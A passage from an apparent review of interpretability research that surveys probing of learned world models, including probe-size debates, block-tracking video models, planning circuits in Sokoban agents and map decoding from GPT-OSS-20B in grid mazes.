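### Control tasks and the case for large probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do without relying on what the network has learned. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" gets tag 17, that tag is correct wherever "dog" appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

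A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was far better at memorising but barely better on the real task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure. Nonlinear probes can be more selective than this. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden units from 1,000 to 10, the probe still scored 97.2% on parts of speech but only 80.6% on the random tags.

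Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties that do not belong to single words. The block world shows the difficulty, because memorising words helps a probe on new sentences where the same words recur, but each video has a new arrangement of blocks, so memorising does not help on the test. In an additional experiment, McMillen and Yilmaz showed how much a large probe can memorise. Probes trained on videos with more varied motion were right 93% of the time on those videos and 6.2% of the time on new ones. Testing on new videos exposes this kind of failure, but it doesn't rule out that a probe has learned a general rule and uses it to compute the answer.

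*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) defends small probes with a mathematical argument. If the model's internal state contains no information about the labels, a probe of limited capacity cannot reach high accuracy on a large enough training set, because it cannot memorise all the labels. McMillen and Yilmaz had 978 training videos with 70 predicted steps each, or 68,460 examples per head. That is about 53 examples for each parameter of the single-cell probe, but the convolutional probe has about 100 parameters for each example. The argument can therefore support only the single-cell probe.

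Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view, under the heading "Bigger Probes are Better". They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the memory R reduces our uncertainty about a fact T. A probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the fact beforehand, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average error, measured in bits. If a block is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells, H(T) is 4 bits. A small probe with an error of 3 bits shows that the memory holds at least 1 bit about the block's position, while a large probe with an error of 1 bit shows that the memory holds at least 3. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter, so on this view one should always use the best probe available.

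A small probe can indeed miss information that is present. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment on models of molecules in which the researchers removed a chemical property from the activations by linear means. A linear probe then found nothing. Boosted trees, the kind of probe that iSEE uses, still recovered between 68% and 95% of the property's variation. The paper regards this as an inflated score and recommends linear probes. By Pimentel and colleagues' definition, the trees were right, because the information had never left. (Arghal and colleagues also found a gap between linear and nonlinear probes in their language model.)

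But Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their definition. Processing can't add information, so a network's activations contain no more information about a fact than its input did. FloWM computes its grid from the frames and actions, and a sufficiently good probe could find the blocks from a recording of those frames and actions. If only information mattered, the recording would be as good a map as the grid. A map differs from a recording in making positions easy to read, and showing this requires reporting the probe's complexity along with its score. Belinkov describes several proposals for doing so.

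*Grid or Nodes?* supplies two points on such a scale, 66.1% for 1,282 parameters and 88.6% for 7.06 million.

Comparing a probe's accuracy across layers is a more direct way to check whether it computes its answers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could read the correct result of a sum from a model's activations, even when the model's own answer was wrong. If the probes had been reading the two numbers and adding them, they should have succeeded in the early layers, where both numbers were already easy to read. They succeeded only in deeper layers, which suggests that they read a partial result that the model had worked out.

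### A memory that stores positions as numbers

McMillen and Yilmaz compare FloWM with a tracker that keeps one record per block, containing its position and velocity as ordinary numbers, so reading the tracker's memory requires no probe. The tracker uses a Kalman filter, which works much like the belief state of Kaelbling and colleagues. The filter keeps a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty, moves the guess forward at each step, and corrects it whenever the block is visible.

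The tracker has an advantage in this comparison because it receives true detections from the simulator, while FloWM has to recognise blocks from camera pixels. The detections include which pixels belong to each block and where the block is on the floor, with an error of about one pixel added. The simulator also supplies the position of the walls and, at scoring time, the match between records and blocks.

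With this help, the tracker finds 90.8% of blocks out of view. It leads FloWM by 2.1 points when FloWM uses the convolutional probe and by almost 25 when FloWM uses the single-cell probe, so the apparent size of the lead depends almost entirely on the probe. McMillen and Yilmaz do not count the 2.1-point lead as a win, because their rebuilt probe scores 90.2% overall and the original scored 96%.

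The tracker also assumes that each block's speed along each axis is either 0 or 1 cells per step, and rounds its estimates to match. Without rounding, an error of 0.02 cells per step would put a block one cell out of place after 50 steps, and the tracker finds only 47.1% of out-of-view blocks.

### Write-back, and why the comparison uses blocks out of view

With the convolutional probe, FloWM scores about eight points higher for blocks in view than for blocks out of view, even though it sees no blocks during the prediction steps. The gap was still 7.5 points when McMillen and Yilmaz compared blocks last seen equally long ago, so more recent sightings of the blocks in view explain little of it. The tracker showed no such gap in the same comparison (−0.1 points).

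They attribute the advantage to the write-back. When a block comes into view during prediction, FloWM renders it and writes the rendered frame into the cells there. At that moment, the probe's accuracy for the block rises from 89.6% to 94.2%, while the tracker's stays at 90.5%, so the blocks becoming easier to locate can't alone explain the probe's gain.

FloWM renders the frame from the grid itself, so writing the frame back cannot add information about where the blocks are. The score rises anyway, presumably because the write-back puts existing information into a form the probe can read more easily. This would also explain why the single-cell probe does well in view and much worse elsewhere.

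The evidence for this cause is indirect. McMillen and Yilmaz also read the grid just before each write, but with a probe trained on grids read after the write. The probe did worse on the pre-write grids even for blocks that had been in view all along (84.1% against 96.5%), so the test could not measure how much of the advantage comes from the write-back.

A score for blocks in view therefore depends on how well FloWM draws as well as on what it remembers. The tracker doesn't draw, so McMillen and Yilmaz compare the two memories on blocks out of view, where there is no write-back. A block that recently left the view may still benefit from an earlier write-back.

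### Accuracy since the last sighting

With the convolutional probe, FloWM's accuracy for blocks out of view is 96% two to four steps after the last sighting, 89% to 90% between 10 and 99 steps, and 82% between 100 and 139 steps. The tracker starts at 97% and ends at 72%. It leads FloWM by six points at 10 to 19 steps and trails by ten after 100 steps.

The grid does not necessarily preserve records better than the tracker. Part of the late gap comes from blocks that appeared in only one frame. One sighting gives the tracker a position but no velocity. At long intervals, it finds 0.6% of such blocks, while FloWM finds 30.2%. FloWM seems to infer a direction from the single frame. Among its answers that matched one of the four possible directions, 89% matched the true one, compared with 25% for guessing. McMillen and Yilmaz have not identified the visual cue. Most of the rest of the gap comes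 from the tracker's matching mistakes, such as updating one block's record with a sighting of another. The researchers looked for both causes only after seeing the results.

### Diagonal motion

FloWM's five copies cover the motion in the original videos exactly. To test motion outside that range, McMillen and Yilmaz made 1,024 videos in which blocks move at up to two cells per step on each axis. The table shows accuracy for blocks out of view. "Built-in" means one cell per step along one axis, as before, and "diagonal" means one cell per step on both axes.

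| Memory | Built-in | Diagonal | Two cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM as released | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM after fine-tuning | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Tracker, at most one cell per step on each axis | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker, up to two cells per step on each axis | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

If a block moves north-east, the east copy carries its record only east, so after five steps the record is five cells too far south. The mix can move content by one cell, so it could in principle add the missing northward step each time. But fine-tuning on the new videos raised the score for diagonal blocks only to 11.0%, and it made FloWM much less accurate on built-in motion. A new model trained from scratch on these videos did no better (8.2% on diagonal blocks), though that model was weak overall and McMillen and Yilmaz trained only one.

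The collapse might have come from the probe, because they had trained the released model's probe on the original kind of motion. Their best evidence against this is the error in FloWM's predicted frames, which doesn't depend on a probe. That error was 23 times higher on the new videos than on the old ones, so the model itself was no longer tracking the blocks. The drop for built-in motion, from 88.6% to 72.7%, is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar memory states may have made the probe less accurate there.

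The tracker fails in the same way when its assumption is wrong. With allowed speeds of 0 and 1, it can represent diagonal motion but not two cells per step. Without any rounding, it would have found 59.5% of the faster blocks, more than it found with the wrong speeds. Correcting this only requires adding one more allowed speed. Covering the same motion with FloWM's built-in shifts would take 25 copies of the grid and about seven million numbers. McMillen and Yilmaz did not train such a model.

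### LOCI: camera direction that an untrained memory also holds

A small probe is less likely to compute the answer itself, but a good score may still not be evidence of learning. One example is *LOCI* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a video model designed to show the same scene again when the camera returns to a place. Half of its layers have a recurrent memory of fixed size. The model receives the camera's position and direction with every frame, and a fixed formula uses them to transform the numbers before they enter this memory.

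Xia and colleagues trained linear probes to read the camera's yaw, its horizontal direction relative to the first frame, from the recurrent memory. On camera paths not used for training, the probes reached an R² of 0.946, with a median error of 3.6 degrees. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) R² was 0.646 lower for a recurrent memory without the camera formula. But probes did about as well on an untrained version with the formula as on the trained one. They conclude that the direction is readable because of how the model encodes the camera, rather than anything it learned.

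LOCI depends on its recurrent memory. When Xia and colleagues reset it after every short chunk of video, the model reproduced revisited scenes less faithfully in 15 of 16 test segments. But the reset erased everything in that memory, so this test does not show whether the model used the camera direction stored there.

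## The Sokoban agent: a map of intended moves that can be edited

In agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers can change what the memory records for a few chosen squares, predict which route the agent will then take, and check whether it takes it. This is a finer test than resetting the whole memory, as Xia and colleagues did with LOCI. The Neural Map and EgoMap papers relied on visualizations of attention instead.

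### Why a wrong push can be fatal

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box moves it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Unless that corner is a target, the player can no longer win, but can still walk around.

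Other mistakes are less obvious. Suppose a target lies at the entrance of a narrow corridor, with a box right beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns the agent a reward but blocks the only way in.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need to remember hidden objects. The map the researchers read from its memory shows which moves the agent is going to make, not where things are. "Intended" here means that the map predicts these moves and also helps cause them.

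### A memory laid out like the board

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory forms a grid and whose updates are convolutions, so the new numbers at each position depend mainly on the old numbers there and at the eight positions around it. The agent has three such layers, stacked on top of each other. Each keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, or 2,048 in all. (As in the blind agents' LSTM, each layer carries two sets of numbers. Bush and colleagues read and edited the set called the cell state.)

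Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, in runs that researchers call ticks. This lets information spread several squares before the agent acts. A shortcut also sends a summary of the whole board to every position.

This design lies between a built-in map and an implicit one, because it makes it easy for each memory position to represent one square, but nobody specified what the 32 numbers should mean. The network has no component designed to predict the effects of a move, so researchers call the agent model-free. The agent learned from reward alone over 250 million steps, then solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before.

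### Reading the intended moves

Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels. The box label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the agent label is the direction of the agent's next step onto it. Either label can also be NEVER. (The paper defines the agent label as the direction from which the agent arrives, but its figures and experiments use the direction of movement, so a step to the right gives the new square the label RIGHT.)

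For example, if the agent is going to push a box three squares to the right, the box label is RIGHT on the box's square and the next two. After the first push, the label on the square the box left changes to NEVER, unless the agent will later push another box off it. The researchers could fill in these labels only after an episode had ended.

They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the memory at each step. The smaller probe takes the 32 numbers at one position and computes a weighted sum for each of the five labels, using 160 weights in total. The larger probe takes the 3 × 3 block of positions centered on that position. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw board.

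Most squares have the label NEVER, so accuracy would be misleading, as it would have been for the blind agents' floor plans. Bush and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines a label's precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and average it over the five labels. A probe that always answers NEVER would average about 0.19. The averages in the table come from the paper's scores for the individual labels, and the ranges cover the three layers.

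| Label | Input to the probe | Agent's memory | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step | One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | One square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The raw-board baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the board shows only what is on it now. The memory of a network with random weights would have been a harder comparison. Still, the probe is unlikely to be computing the answer itself, as McMillen and Yilmaz's large probe partly did in the block world. The Sokoban probe is only a weighted sum of 32 numbers, which cannot solve a level, so the network must have done most of the computation.

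Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the plan for each square at that square's own position, because the larger probe adds little. The box-label results fit this conclusion in the middle layer, where the gain from the larger probe is about 0.01. In the other two layers the gain is about 0.07, so some of the information there lies in neighbouring positions.

The researchers also tested whether the memory holds a list of actions, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Probes with 10,240 weights that took in a whole layer did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. As far as linear probes can detect, the memory arranges the plan by place rather than by time.

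### Changing the plan at chosen squares

A probe that predicts the agent's moves may still be reading numbers that the agent ignores. To test this, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the memory:

g′ = g + wₖ.

Here g is the list of 32 numbers at one square, and wₖ is the list of weights that the probe uses for label k. Suppose a square had only two numbers, (0.5, 0.2), and the weights were (1, 0) for NEVER and (0, 1) for RIGHT. NEVER would score 0.5 and RIGHT 0.2, so the probe would output NEVER. Adding the weights for RIGHT to the square's numbers gives (0.5, 1.2), which changes the output to RIGHT. Adding these weights always raises the score for RIGHT, but the agent's route will change only if the network uses the same numbers.

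In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, which the agent can reach by a short or a long path. Without intervention, it takes the short one. At every step, the researchers added the weights for NEVER at each square of the short path. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long path, until the agent stepped onto that square. They did not intervene on the rest of the long path.

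The Box-Shortcut levels apply the same idea to a box. Three boxes already stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. The researchers marked the short route as NEVER and added the direction of the long route at the box's starting square.

They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated everything with the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows how often each kind of edit succeeded.

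| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained probe | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The clearest result is for boxes in layer 3, where random edits almost never worked. (Arghal and colleagues got weaker effects when they edited a language model's activations.) The Agent-Shortcut results are harder to judge, because random edits also succeeded in about three levels out of ten. Success rates varied so widely among the five random probes that, in each layer, at least one must have succeeded in more than half the levels. The agent has only two routes to choose from, so a large disturbance along the short one may be enough to divert it, regardless of what the edit represents.

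When the researchers left out the NEVER edits and changed only the direction, success fell much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels than in the Box-Shortcut levels. This is further evidence that much of the effect on the agent's path came from closing off the short route.

The decoded maps give better evidence that the edits changed a plan. In the paper's examples, the researchers added a direction at only one square on the longer route. After four steps with the edits in place, the probe showed that the network had extended the agent's or the box's planned path along that route, well beyond the edited square.

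Edits can also improve the agent's play. In 200 levels with a corridor like the one described earlier, the unedited agent always failed because it pushed the nearby box into the entrance. Bush and colleagues changed either the plan for the agent, by adding a step into the corridor, or the plan for the box, by adding a push out of the way. The agent then solved many of the levels. The best layer to edit depended on which change was made. In layer 2, adding the agent's step was highly successful, but adding the box push worked no better than a random edit.

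### How the plan forms between moves

The probe can read the memory after every tick, so it shows plans that the agent never carries out. In one of the paper's examples, the first decoded plan pushes a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan takes the first box to its target by a longer route. In another example, two boxes initially have routes to the same target, and then one is rerouted to a different target.

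Many routes grow a square or two at a time. Some extend from a box towards a target, others from a target back towards a box, and several can grow during the same tick. These patterns come from selected examples, which don't show how often each one occurs.

In a more systematic test over 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later moves more closely as the ticks went by. Extra time also helped in corridor levels, and it helped more when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10, and three for length 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and once it reached the entrance, the plan no longer put a box at the entrance.

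The map can also go out of date, even with the whole board in view. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to avoid it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan switched to it in three of the five examples shown and kept the longer route in the other two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

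### A parallel test on harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent at about the same time. They adapted their probes partly from those of Bush and colleagues, so the labels are nearly the same. They used hard levels from a standard collection instead of purpose-built ones. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

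They also edited the memory more precisely. Adding a fixed list of weights, as Bush and colleagues did, changes every square by the same amount, whatever it already holds. Taufeeque and colleagues instead raised the score of the chosen direction to a set level α, and only if it was below that level:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖².

Here h is the memory at the square and p is the probe's list of weights for the chosen direction. The edit also sets the scores of the other labels to zero. In the two-number example with α = 1, it changes (0.5, 0.2) to (0, 1).

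The box edits changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a position from which it could not reach a target. The researchers therefore also counted how often an edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions, which was 82.5% of the time. This higher figure does not show that the agent resists only pushes that would trap a box in this way, because allowing three attempts raises the success rate anyway. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed in 87% of cases.

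Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with the best of three directions, whereas the same kind of edit worked in over 90% of the Agent-Shortcut levels. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. Bush and colleagues marked a whole path as closed and kept it closed, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square. Many of their cases also came from moments when the agent was pushing a box, when the box's route largely determines where the agent goes.

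In most cases, the edits also did not last. Once the researchers stopped enforcing a poor route, the agent worked out a better one and followed it. This is expected, because the network can see the whole board and recompute its plan from it. A blind agent whose record of a wall has been wrong for a hundred steps cannot correct it by looking at the board.

The decoded plan helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a small circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles and raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. Circling seems to give the network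 time to improve its plan, although someone who saw only the behaviour might think the agent was lost.

### Channels that carry paths

Both studies combined many numbers to read the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that much of this combining was unnecessary. Each of the agent's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels and found 20 that each mark where the agent will push a box in one direction. For example, a "box-right" channel is active on every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Ten others do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions.

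Anyone can read these path channels by laying them over the board, after correcting for a shift of up to two squares. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others look further ahead. The longer range matters when two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions. The earlier probes record only the next push at each square, so they miss the later one. A long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the first, and then a short-term channel takes it over.

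To test whether the agent relies on what these channels carry from one move to the next, the researchers set the stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. Zeroing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Zeroing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while zeroing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The agent therefore uses its stored plan even though it could start planning again from the current board.

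However, a plan of this kind does not require memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network that carries nothing over between moves, and a probe could read future box pushes from its activations with an F1 of 84.5%. That network has to work out its plan again at every move, and it solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC.

Editing the path channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the agent's own steps. The best previous results with probes were 82.5% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find numbers that predict the plan, including some that are only correlated with it, rather than the numbers that cause the behaviour. The gap for the agent's steps supports this conclusion. For boxes, the margins of error overlap, so the probe seems to have found mostly the numbers that cause the behaviour.

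### One path, extended square by square

The channels also show how the network builds a plan. In each update, a small grid of learned weights, called a kernel, determines how much activity each square receives from its neighbours. In the box-right channel, a forward kernel passes activity to the square on the right, and a backward kernel passes it to the square on the left.

For example, suppose a straight corridor has a box at square 1 and a target at square 6. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5, so the box-right channel should end up active on those five. When the board enters the network, other kernels activate square 1, because a box is there, and square 5, because a target is next to it. In this simplified version with invented numbers, every square then adds half of each neighbour's value to its own, up to a maximum of 1. The target subtracts 0.5 on its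 own square.

| Update | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two ends meet at square 3 after two updates. If activity spread only from the box, it would need four updates to reach square 5. The subtraction at the target stops the path from extending past it.

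If the corridor bends downwards at square 3, another kernel passes activity from "right" at square 2 to "down" at square 3. The kernels for turns are weaker than the straight ones, so a path continues straight where it can. After the agent pushes the box, the new board cancels the activity on the square the box left, so the stored path gets shorter as the agent carries it out.

Walls produce negative values, and the same kernels spread these back along the path. In one large level, a path growing back from the target took a wrong turn and ran into a wall. Negative activity then weakened it back to the junction, and another branch replaced it. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the path continued through the wall. They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels. Editing the long-term channels stopped the path from shrinking 85.1% of the time, but editing the short-term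 channels did so only 48.9% of the time. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels often serve other purposes.

This account also explains why the agent fails on large boards. It solves zigzag courses on boards up to 15 × 15 squares. On larger boards, the activity fades before the path is complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2, the agent solved these courses on boards up to 25 × 25. They also found path channels and extension kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

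### Does this amount to search?

The three papers agree that the agent has a plan and acts on it. They disagree about whether it searches for that plan, partly because they disagree about what "search" means. Bush and colleagues' definition requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. They describe what they saw as a search that starts from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Their evidence is that unworkable routes appear in the decoded map and are then replaced by workable ones.

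In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more narrowly, as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. They had seen plans change over time but had not found two present at once, or any mechanism for choosing between them. A probe could recover the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly from the whole memory, but they found no separate values for separate plans. The number of extra steps the agent needed for a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This last result is weak evidence, since different levels can be hard for different search methods.

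The 2025 analysis found some of what had been missing. The agent can hold competing routes, drop those that run into walls, and select one. In a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right, both routes were initially active at similar strength. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other through kernels with negative weights. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed those kernels, both routes stayed active. The kernels also encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, which is part of a model of the game.

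However, the network does not seem to choose by comparing the routes' lengths. The researchers started the memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route was instead three squares short, the agent took the shorter one. Normally the agent takes a short route because it connects first, so it behaves as if it preferred short routes. This looks like search under the broader definition, but it is at best a partial case under the narrower one, because activity on a route reflects how well its pieces connect and not the reward the whole plan would bring.

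Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as proof that some trained systems are mesa-optimizers, meaning that they themselves pursue a goal through internal reasoning. They point out that the learned preference differs from the training reward, which penalizes every step, although the difference is harmless here. Whether the label fits depends on whether joining boxes to targets by local rules counts as pursuing a goal.

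The agent's coordination of several boxes is less well understood. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, and the 2025 account doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it settles on, for no apparent reason. Bush and colleagues show the agent revising its plans so that they no longer send two boxes to the same target, but Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which it keeps trying to do so indefinitely.

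## A language model in a grid world: judging actions by the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model's bad moves in a maze were sensible ones based on a wrong picture of its surroundings. They decoded a map of the maze from the model's activations, worked out the best moves on that map, and checked whether the model's mistakes in the real maze were among them. The Sokoban agent's memory had the same layout as its board, but a language model's activations aren't arranged like the maze, so a probe has to extract the spatial information from numbers that also serve many other purposes.

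### The task

The model is GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download. At every move it receives a square grid as text, with a symbol marking each cell as wall, open, goal or agent. It writes some reasoning, then answers UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and their wall density ranges from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze without loops).

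The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and density, and ran the model ten times on each grid. They counted an action as correct if it was on a shortest path to the goal. The share of correct actions fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference.

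The whole grid is visible at every move, so the study tests how the model represents what it currently sees rather than what it remembers. Arghal and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent could see only three cells in any direction and received a record of its earlier moves. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also headed for known dead ends, so the researchers left partial observability to later work.

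### Asking about one cell at a time

The language model processes text in units called tokens, and each layer produces a list of 2,880 numbers for every token. Arghal and colleagues read these numbers at three formatting tokens between the grid and the model's reasoning: the marker that ends one message, the marker that starts the next, and the label that names the model as its writer. They also read the same kinds of token after the reasoning, just before the model gives its answer. They used layers 7, 15 and 23 of the model's 24 (total from the review *LLMs4All* (2025)). Most of their results are for layer 15 at the tokens before the reasoning.

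None of the activations corresponds to a particular cell of the grid, so the researchers gave a probe the activations along with the row and column of one cell, and trained it to predict what was in that cell. The probe classified each cell as agent, goal, wall, open or "padding", which means that the cell lies outside the grid. To draw an 11 × 11 map, they ran the probe 121 times on the same activations, once for each cell.

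The method is based on *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves. They then used a probe to decode the board from the model's activations, with as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. When they edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different disc on one square, the model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

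### How good the map is

A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best accuracy in the paper was 75.7%, on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. (In the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues, the figures for that size are 74.7% for the nonlinear probe and 31.6% for the linear one, and 39.1% is the linear probe's accuracy on 15 × 15 grids.) The researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

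That conclusion doesn't follow, because a linear probe could hardly have succeeded at this task. It computes the score for a label such as "wall" as

score = w · activations + a × row + b × column + constant.

The activations add the same amount to this score in every cell of the grid, so they can't raise the score for "wall" in one cell and lower it in the next. Such a probe can't even label the ring of walls around the edge of the grid correctly, because the cells it gives any one label always form a single patch without a hole. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell, as Li and colleagues did for each Othello square. Their linear probes also did badly, getting over 20% of squares wrong. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes can read the board well if the labels are "mine" and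 "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

The 75.7% is hard to judge as well, since a probe can get many cells right from their coordinates alone. Suppose an 11 × 11 grid has a ring of 40 wall cells and 25 more walls inside. A map made without the activations, with the ring marked as wall and everything else as open, would get 94 of the 121 cells right, or 78%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the real probe because Arghal and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of examples for each label, which makes it mark far too many cells as agent or goal.

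The agent and the goal are better evidence because their positions vary between grids. The single most likely cell was the agent's exact position in 83% of cases on 7 × 7 grids and 40% on 15 × 15 grids. For the goal, the figures were 80% and 20%. Random guessing among the 169 inner cells of the largest grids would succeed 0.6% of the time. The average error on those grids was less than two steps, so the activations contain rough positions. The paper does not include an untrained baseline.

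When the probe labels each cell independently, it marks too many cells as agent or goal. On 11 × 11 grids, it labels 85% of true agent cells correctly, but only 21% of the cells it labels "agent" are right. The average decoded map therefore has about four agents (0.85 / 0.21) and, by the same calculation, five or six goals.

The probe does worse on inner walls than its overall wall score suggests. On 11 × 11 grids it finds 68% of wall cells, which would be 44 of the 65 in the example above. If those 44 include all 40 cells of the outer ring, the probe has found only four of the 25 inner walls that determine the route.

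### What changes after the model reasons

On 11 × 11 grids, the map's accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The loss was uneven across kinds of cell, measured by the share of each kind that the probe found.

| Cell | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 68% | 68% |
| Open | 81% | 51% |
| Agent | 85% | 55% |
| Goal | 83% | 56% |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the activations. Once the model has settled on a move, it has less use for the layout and more for whatever supports the move itself. In line with this, a nonlinear probe for the distance to the goal was off by 3.16 steps on average before reasoning and 2.67 after. (Its R² fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36, so the improvement is not clear-cut.)

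They also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten actions from the same three tokens. A decoder had to output all ten at once, so it could not use its guess at one step to work out the next. The smallest decoder got the next action right 45.5% of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning and 50.6% using those from after it. A medium-sized decoder reached 66.5% with the activations from after the reasoning. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more useful. With these, the medium-sized decoder predicted the first five actions without an error in 7.3% of cases.

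Random guessing would get five actions right 0.1% of the time, but that is a low baseline because routes often run straight. If each move repeats the previous one 70% of the time, a decoder that guesses the first action at random and repeats it would get all five right 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴). The evidence for a plan several moves long is therefore much weaker than for the next move. The largest decoder did no better overall than the medium-sized one, which makes it less likely that the decoders were solving the mazes themselves.

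Another explanation for the fall from 75% to 60% is that the model still has the map, but at earlier tokens. Unlike an LSTM's memory state, the activations at those tokens don't change as the model adds text, and later tokens can draw on them. The model can therefore still use the grid in the prompt and the three tokens before the reasoning when it answers. The two percentages come from different places in the text, so the fall does not show that the model has forgotten anything.

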